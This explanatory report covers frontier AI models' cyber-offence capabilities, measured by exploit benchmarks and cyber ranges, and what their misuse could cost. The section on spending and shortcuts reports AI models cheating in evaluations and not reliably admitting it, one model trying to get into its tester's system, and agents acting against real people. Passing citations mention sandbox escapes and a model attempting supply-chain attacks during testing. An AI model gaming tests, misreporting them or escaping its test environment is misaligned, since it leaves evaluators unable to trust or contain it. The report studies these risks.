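# Cyber-Offence Capabilities of Frontier AI Models and the Damage Their Misuse Could Cause

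## The question and the terms it needs

Cyber-offence capability is an AI model's ability to attack computer systems by finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them, and moving through a network to reach the attacker's goal. These abilities come from general skill at programming and reasoning. Defenders want them too, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. This made it a pressing question how much harm such a model would do in the wrong hands. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reports the decision, Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security, but it did not estimate the damage. A company has some interest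 in describing its own product as powerful, so outside confirmation matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute judged the model's hacking ability a "step up" from that of other leading models, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a commentary in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released to the public a model of the same class as the one it had held back less than three months earlier. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping attackers. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect hacking requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic kept a version with the cyber safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, for vetted defenders. The US government then ordered access to both models suspended, and Anthropic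 later restored it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, continues this arrangement with a single underlying model, offered as Fable to everyone with strong safeguards and as Mythos to approved organisations that apply.

So the capability is already in general use, but behind safeguards. Much now depends on how well those safeguards work and how soon someone releases an equally able model without them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards.

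### Flaws, exploits and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not allow. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. This report uses the narrower sense because nearly all the evidence on AI models concerns software.

An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are distinct tasks that require different skills, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Several of the definitions below come from that report, which was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only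 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities. Its commentary therefore treats Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits unaided as a larger novelty than its ability to find vulnerabilities.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of, so no fix exists. Once the maker learns of it, it takes time to write a patch, which is an update that removes the flaw, and more time for users to install it. Until they do, an exploit for the flaw still works against them, even if the flaw is publicly known.

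Exploits vary enormously in power. GovAI calls an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim (such as opening an email), lets an attacker remotely run any code with an administrator's permissions or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems. Elite exploits matter most for worms, hostile programs that spread from machine to machine without the attacker having to break into each one.

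An exploit is usually one part of a longer operation. The US non-profit MITRE maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, which divides an intrusion into stages by the attacker's aim at each. The descriptions of the stages here follow a summary by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

| Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information for planning the operation. |
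| Resource development | Assembles the means to carry it out. |
| Initial access | Enters the network. |
| Execution | Runs hostile code inside it. |
| Persistence | Secures the foothold against being lost. |
| Privilege escalation | Obtains wider permissions. |
| Defence evasion | Tries to escape notice. |
| Credential access | Steals account names and passwords. |
| Discovery | Learns what the network contains. |
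| Lateral movement | Reaches further machines in the network. |
| Collection | Gathers the data the operation is after. |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside. |
| Exfiltration | Takes the data out. |
| Impact | Disrupts, alters or destroys systems or data. |

Real attacks can skip or repeat stages, and the hardest stage depends on the kind of attack. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the elite exploit is the main obstacle for a data-destroying worm, while espionage and attacks on infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities. A model that excels at exploits but little else would therefore raise the odds of a worm far more than the odds of long-term espionage.

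### Five tiers of attacker

A model helps some people more than others. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five tiers, using a scale from the research institute RAND. An attacker's tier reflects the most demanding operation they can mount. The staff, time and money listed below are for one operation, not a year's work.

| Tier | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget, up to | Estimated number |
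|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | About 1 million |
| TA2 | Individual professional hacker | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Well-known criminal group, well-resourced terrorist or industrial-espionage organisation | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 100–1,000 |
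| TA4 | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | 10–50 |
| TA5 | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | About 5 |

The counts come from a small survey and are rough. The scale treats each state as a single attacker, however many teams it runs, and everyone within a tier as equally able. The tiers are also unevenly spaced, since the budget rises tenfold at some steps and a hundredfold at others.

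The tiers make it possible to be specific about uplift, the increase in what an attacker can achieve by using a model. Uplift to TA2 could reach tens of thousands of people, while uplift to TA5 would apply to about five governments, which can already do most of what a model offers. AI companies' own rules deal mainly with the lower tiers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a review by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' policies, found that the policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may be able to do the greatest harm.

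### What makes a network classified

An ordinary company network connects to the internet because the business needs it to, and the owner decides how much security is worth paying for. Most government networks are similar. They handle payroll, benefits and correspondence, and the information on them can be sensitive without being classified.

A classified network carries information that a government has officially judged would damage national security if disclosed. US rules set three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. Users need a security clearance and a reason to see the material. Governments usually keep these networks separate from the internet and house the equipment in controlled premises. Halstead and Righetti observe that government systems storing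 classified intelligence are much harder to breach than the systems of most small and medium-sized firms, so the balance between attack and defence is different. A model's success against commercial software is therefore weak evidence about classified systems, and a June 2026 claim about such systems needs separate evidence.

Espionage also causes a different kind of loss. When a company's machines stop working, the company can add up its lost revenue and repair bills. When a rival state reads secret files, the victim may have no financial loss to measure. Breaches of unclassified systems can also be serious. China's hack of the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, struck unclassified systems and still compromised security-clearance data on millions of Americans. Halstead and Righetti name it as an example of geopolitical cost but leave all such costs out of their estimates,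 partly because economic losses are easier to study without access to classified information.

### Four meanings of "the damage"

Public debate tends to treat any large dollar figure as the damage an AI model would do. Such figures can measure quite different things.

A worst case is the loss if nearly everything goes the attacker's way, without an estimate of how likely that is. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread in 2017, could have cost on the order of $100 billion.

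Expected annual loss is the average yearly damage, calculated by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability of happening within the year and adding up the results. Halstead and Righetti derive an expected loss on the order of $1 billion a year from the same two worms, the only data-destroying ones since 2009 to cost at least $1 billion. That is a hundredth of their worst case, but the two figures are consistent. An expected loss does not predict the damage in any particular year, because most years would bring no such worm and a rare year would bring losses many times the average.

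Marginal damage is the damage that occurs with the model available minus the damage that would have occurred anyway. The second term is large, since Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might already cost the world around $500 billion a year, none of which is attributable to a model that criminals have yet to use. The result depends heavily on what one assumes would happen without the model. Halstead and Righetti compare against a world in which AI stops improving. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably compare against a world in which a competitor releases a similar one six months later, which would give a smaller figure for the same model.

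Finally, a loss estimate can include or leave out defenders' gains from the same models. Halstead and Righetti assume no benefit to defence in their formula for marginal damage, but they discuss that benefit separately and think it depends on timing. They expect the risk from worms to rise in the first weeks and months after a model's release, because users are slow to install patches. Defenders could plausibly start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software that its makers have checked with AI replaces older software, though Halstead and Righetti consider the longer-term balance ambiguous. An estimate that includes defenders' gains therefore needs to state the date it applies to.

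An example with invented numbers shows how far these quantities can diverge. Suppose that in any year a country suffers a small attack costing $1 billion, a large attack costing $20 billion, or no attack.

| Invented situation | Chance of small attack | Chance of large attack | Expected annual loss | Change from "no model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10% | 1% | $300 million | – |
| Only attackers use the model | 20% | 3% | $800 million | +$500 million |
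| Defenders use it too, early on | 12% | 1.5% | $420 million | +$120 million |
| Defenders use it too, later | 5% | 0.5% | $150 million | −$150 million |

The worst case is $20 billion in every row, so the model does not change it. When only attackers have the model, the expected loss is $800 million, of which $500 million is marginal damage. Once defenders have had time to use it, the model reduces the expected loss by $150 million. Four people could each quote a different one of these figures for the same imaginary country, and all of them would be correct.

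### From capability to damage

Turning a model's test score into an estimate of damage in money takes several steps, and the estimate can go wrong at any of them. In order, the steps are capability, attacker, access, successful attacks, damage and valuation.

Capability is what a model can do under test. Testers use capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises where the goal is to recover a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a multi-step attack can run safely. They may also run a red-team test, an authorised attack on an organisation's own systems to find their weaknesses. The next step towards damage requires an attacker who wants to cause the harm and needs the model's help to do it.

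That attacker can use the capability only with access to the model. Safeguards and vetting restrict access imperfectly. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can remove its safeguards altogether.

Even a capable attacker with full access may fail against a real target. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examined a scenario with $100 billion of damage and found no single narrow technical bottleneck. The limiting factor appeared to be the capacity to coordinate different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A test of exploit-writing does not measure that capacity.

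Successful attacks then cause damage. Direct loss falls on the organisations attacked, and indirect loss on the suppliers, customers and others who depend on them. Valuation means estimating the total in money. This is hard for an idle factory and harder for stolen secrets, where the closest thing to a record of the loss is a damage assessment, a government's official review of the harm it suffered from a compromise of classified information.

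There is less evidence for the later steps between capability and damage. AI companies mostly set their safety thresholds at the capability step because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, thresholds based on risk would measure what matters more directly but need estimates that are too uncertain to apply reliably. The Forum also says that how test performance translates into risk remains an open question. Governments and companies hold further evidence that they have not released. This report uses only published findings and estimates, and describes no attack techniques.

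## What the models do in tests

Capture-the-flag tasks are the simplest tests of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four levels. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) defines each level by who could typically solve its tasks. The lowest level is for people with a technical background but little security experience, the second for people with roughly one to three years' experience, the third for people with roughly three to ten, and the highest for experts with more than ten.

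No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That score probably rests on few tasks, since only eight of the 70 tasks AISI uses to compare models over time are expert-level.

AISI also uses tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving. It measures each task's length as the time a human expert needs to solve it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

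In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this estimate was revised in February 2026 to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The time horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

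Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the doubling time for hacking at 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus tested its method with ten security professionals.

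The method no longer works well for the newest models because the tasks are too easy for them. AISI's set has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped its use of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) at 2.5 million per task. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 represented a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

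A capture-the-flag score also combines two abilities, finding a flaw and exploiting it. The test systems are designed to be solvable, while real software may not have a flaw that can be exploited. Separate tests of the two abilities show more clearly what changed in 2026.

### Finding flaws

The ability to find flaws is hard to measure. *CyberGym*, one of the largest tests in this area, measures it only partly, because the model has to reproduce flaws that someone else has already found. The test uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 widely used software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input does not crash the repaired version.

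In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, the research organisation Epoch AI suspects that the best models are also close to the highest possible score on CyberGym. It found no test still hard enough to separate the leading models by how well they find flaws in source code.

In an internal test that comes closer, Anthropic runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can produce on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. The upper steps require some exploit writing, so this test also mixes the two abilities.

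Most of the remaining evidence comes from companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May.

That could be because Mythos Preview is far better at finding flaws than earlier models, or because companies suddenly spent far more on looking for them. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use. Separating the two explanations would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how large the improvement is on a fixed budget.

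The participants' own reports are mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it already. Its lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was more advanced than earlier tools at finding problems. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find.

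Some further evidence suggests that older models could have done much of the work. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching a whole program for it, so this result does not show that the small models would have found the flaws on their own.

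False alarms matter because a person has to check each one. In their April 2026 essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had not published how often Mythos Preview wrongly reported sound code as flawed. They acknowledged that security contractors had looked at 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity ratings 89 per cent of the time. But a figure for selected reports does not give the error rate of the unfiltered output. Later users, including curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare, reported few false alarms.

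Models have continued to improve. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without human help.

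### Turning flaws into exploits

A crash shows that a program has a real flaw that an attacker can reach, but it doesn't give the attacker control. To take control, the attacker usually has to gain several limited abilities to manipulate the program and combine them until it runs the attacker's own code.

Until 2026, models could rarely turn software flaws into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. Anthropic had it try to exploit them, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. Mozilla had repaired the flaws by then.

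At that point, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability. Two harder ones soon appeared. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on both, and on a third test of Anthropic's own.

ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other applications. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. Software then checks which of 16 capabilities the exploit would give an attacker. V8's main internal defence, a sandbox that confines the effects of a flaw, stays on.

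Every model could trigger the flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 and some later models made progress inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it, doing so for more than half of the flaws. It achieved the highest result, the ability to run any code within V8, for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model achieved this with the standard set-up, although one did for two flaws with the help of proprietary software.

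Some of the exploits were also unusually good. The publicly known exploits for one flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt at a real target.

The second test, ExploitGym, is broader and covers 898 repaired flaws in V8, in the core of the Linux operating system, and in a range of other open-source programs. In each case, the model has two hours to run code on a target machine with permissions it should not have. According to *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15.

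Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17 per cent of the total, but that understates its ability because some of the flaws do not allow an attacker to run code. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that about 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow this. On that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded in 25 to 29 per cent of the cases where success was possible.

The main ExploitGym results come from targets with several common defences switched off. When the researchers switched widely used defences on, some attempts still succeeded. Mythos Preview was only moderately ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym but far ahead of every other model on ExploitBench, where the sandbox stays on. The difference in defences may help explain this, as Mythos Preview's lead seems to have been largest on well-defended software.

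Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests whether models can exploit smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. The version in the May results used 12 contracts whose real-world exploitation became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. That total depends on how much money the 12 contracts held, so it is not an estimate of the damage the model could do.

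Cheng and colleagues explain why Anthropic regards exploit writing as the step change. Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but the company was most concerned that it could use them to gain limited forms of control over a program and then combine these into a complete attack. Many more people and tools can find a flaw than can exploit one in well-defended software. If a model can write the exploit, attackers need much less expertise.

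Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

According to the review, some people saw no difference between the two models because several outside testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the first comparisons used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

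The abilities to find flaws and to write exploits for them are partly linked, since a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. Better exploit writing therefore also helps defenders decide which flaws to repair first.

Since May, the leading models have moved well beyond these results. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5.1 meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests, according to the company's system card, the document that accompanies a release and reports its safety tests. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on ExploitBench, only months after that test was introduced as one of the few that were hard enough.

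OpenAI also tested Astra on a new version of ExploitBench, made from flaws of the previous three months, and it scored 39.0 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. Its perfect score on the original test therefore does not mean that it can exploit any flaw in V8. The newer flaws may be harder, or the models' training data may have contained discussions of the older ones, which would make the original test too easy. Either explanation would make 39 per cent the better guide to how Astra would do against a newly discovered flaw.

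The same commentary puts Astra at 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. If OpenAI counted all 898 flaws, as the original researchers did, Astra's rate is more than twice Mythos Preview's and roughly two-thirds of the highest possible rate.

### Running a whole intrusion

An attacker with a good exploit still has to get from one compromised machine to the goal. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do this by itself. AISI built a range called The Last Ones that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

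In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an organisation with industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack the equipment itself.

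AISI then tested a later version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI concludes that a model's ability can rise noticeably between versions, without a new release to draw attention to the change.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company network in important ways. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in. Nobody defends the ranges, and they lack much of the security software that real companies use. The model is also not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. A real intruder who triggers an alarm may lose access within minutes, and the defenders may fix the weakness that let the intruder in. For these reasons, AISI concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

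AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency. These have protections such as real-time antivirus software. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted a chain of weaknesses, so a solution was known to exist. The hardest new range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted route.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

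A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which had published the model's parameters in November, with the model Anthropic had released in June. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives the individual scores, which appear below with AISI's earlier results.

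| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life (better defended) | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life (better defended) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |
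| Doing Life Advanced (harder) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Zero Energy (hardest) | Claude Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (hardest) | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the table does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is better or worse than Mythos 5. The differences between models are much clearer on Zero Energy, which some models solved consistently and others never solved.

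In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that estimate, since its parameters came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5 was released in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

Other developers' models have done much worse than Anthropic's on whole intrusions. CyScenarioBench, a test by the evaluation company Irregular, requires a model to carry out an attack from start to finish. In scores Epoch AI collected from the developers' own reports, Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6 per cent. Google's older Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero.

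Irregular also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, and its results suggest that the remaining weakness is evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Evasion matters most when a network has active defenders, which the early ranges lacked. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

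This is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rating. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

Before the release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and Gooding describes Astra as the company's first model to reach it. A cautious company might apply the rating before anyone has seen a model defeat a fully hardened network. OpenAI may also have seen successes in its tests that Irregular did not, since the two used different targets.

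### Spending, repeated attempts and shortcuts

Test scores depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. In a summary of later work, AISI reports that raising such limits changes both models' measured ability and how fast the field appears to advance. An attacker with a large budget may therefore get more from a model than its published score suggests.

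An attempt costs little by the standards of professional hacking, so an attacker can afford many failures. A full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

Scores also depend heavily on how a test counts repeated attempts. AISI reports the share of attempts that succeed. For its own ranges, OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that scores 30 per cent by AISI's method has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding by OpenAI's.

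The better measure depends on the attack. A criminal trying thousands of companies can ignore the failures, so one success in 16 may be enough. A spy targeting one particular network may get only one attempt before its defenders notice.

Scores can also be too high because a model found a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as an action that breaks the rules of a task, or falls outside its scope, to reach the goal in an unintended way. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software for the answer.

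Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI staff read the records of its published tests to exclude successes achieved by cheating, and as far as they know none got through. They expect this checking to become harder as models improve. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked them about their behaviour.

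Some of this behaviour has reached systems and people outside the tests. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. It did no damage. AISI disclosed a more serious incident later in 2026, in which AI agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Testers need realistic conditions to learn what a model can do, but those conditions also give the model more opportunity to cause harm during the test.

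AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the main ExploitGym experiments also ran without safeguards. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but an ordinary customer gets much less help than the unrestricted models gave in these tests.

### Unusual software

Nearly all the software in these tests is well known and widely used, including V8, Firefox, Linux and the main open-source projects. Schneier and Lie argue that language models work best on material that resembles their training data, which includes a great deal about such programs. They expected Mythos Preview to be weakest on rare or private software, such as industrial control systems, medical device software, regional banking systems and older embedded computers.

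The exploit tests cannot confirm or refute this, because they use the kind of software on which Schneier and Lie expect models to do well. Cooling Tower is the closest thing to a test of industrial systems. The later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, which is some evidence that such models can handle industrial settings. But Cooling Tower is a single simulation, and its designers planted the weaknesses.

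A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that software for industrial systems, medical devices and regional banks is typically so insecure that finding its flaws hardly requires a model like Mythos. If so, a model could be less skilled with such software and still attack it successfully.

Schneier on Security also cautions that an attacker who already knows a specialised field could supply the knowledge the model lacks, and use its reasoning to examine systems that Anthropic's engineers do not know how to check. A control-systems engineer working with the model might find flaws that neither would find alone. Tests of the model working alone do not measure this, so they may understate the danger to specialised systems from the few people who understand them.

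## Which attackers gain, and what safeguards withhold

A model's hacking ability is most useful to an attacker who could not otherwise do the same thing. A leading state already employs people who find zero-days and write exploits, so the model saves it some time and money. A lone professional who can manage every part of an attack except the exploit gains much more, because the model supplies the exploit.

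*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes throughput uplift, which lets attackers do more of what they can already do, from capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. The kind of uplift a model provides depends on what was limiting the attacker.

### The costly steps of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out which steps hold attackers back. They started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks in over 20 countries, recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff. The examples they list are mostly modest. Attackers used AI to research known flaws and the organisations they were targeting, get help with malicious scripts, make fraudulent emails more persuasive, and search large stores of data for sensitive documents.

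These records show where attackers wanted help, but not which steps are expensive. So the researchers also asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts about thirteen major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry, NotPetya and the hack of the Office of Personnel Management. The experts estimated how long a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers priced that time at $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total.

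The study divides an attack into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that is simpler than MITRE's.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | Builds the hostile program or other means of attack | 9 of 13 | 36% |
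| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access or control | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 of 13 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys what the attack was for | 5 of 13 | 18% |

Weaponisation cost about $207,000 on average, or roughly five months of one expert's time. The last stage cost $525,000 on average, but excluding a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, lowers that to $16,500.

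If a model made weaponisation free, an attacker who could already do everything in the table would save a little over a third of the cost, which is useful but not transformative. An attacker who lacked only the ability to weaponise would become able to carry out the attack. The average share therefore understates the model's value to the second attacker.

The cost estimates are rough, since only one or two experts worked on each attack before a colleague reviewed the work. The researchers also chose attacks that had done, or could have done, exceptional damage, so ordinary fraud may have quite different bottlenecks. They concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale, but their model test is now out of date. The Gemini model they tested solved only 11 of 50 hacking tasks.

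For spies, the main obstacle may be staying undetected after the break-in, since a long-term operation fails if the defenders notice it. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was far worse at evading detection than at exploiting flaws, which suggests that models still help less with staying undetected than with the earlier steps.

### Why the strongest exploits are scarce

Elite exploits, which can spread a worm without any action by the victims, are the clearest example of a single step that otherwise capable attackers lack. Halstead and Righetti cite the events of 2017 as evidence. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya, so they evidently had the other skills they needed.

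Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would still be willing to release a worm if they could.

An elite exploit reportedly sells to brokers for $1 million to $7 million and costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop. An individual professional (TA2) has at most $10,000 for an operation, a tenth of the lowest development cost. A criminal group (TA3) could spend its whole $1 million budget on one elite exploit at the lowest broker price and have nothing left for the rest of the attack.

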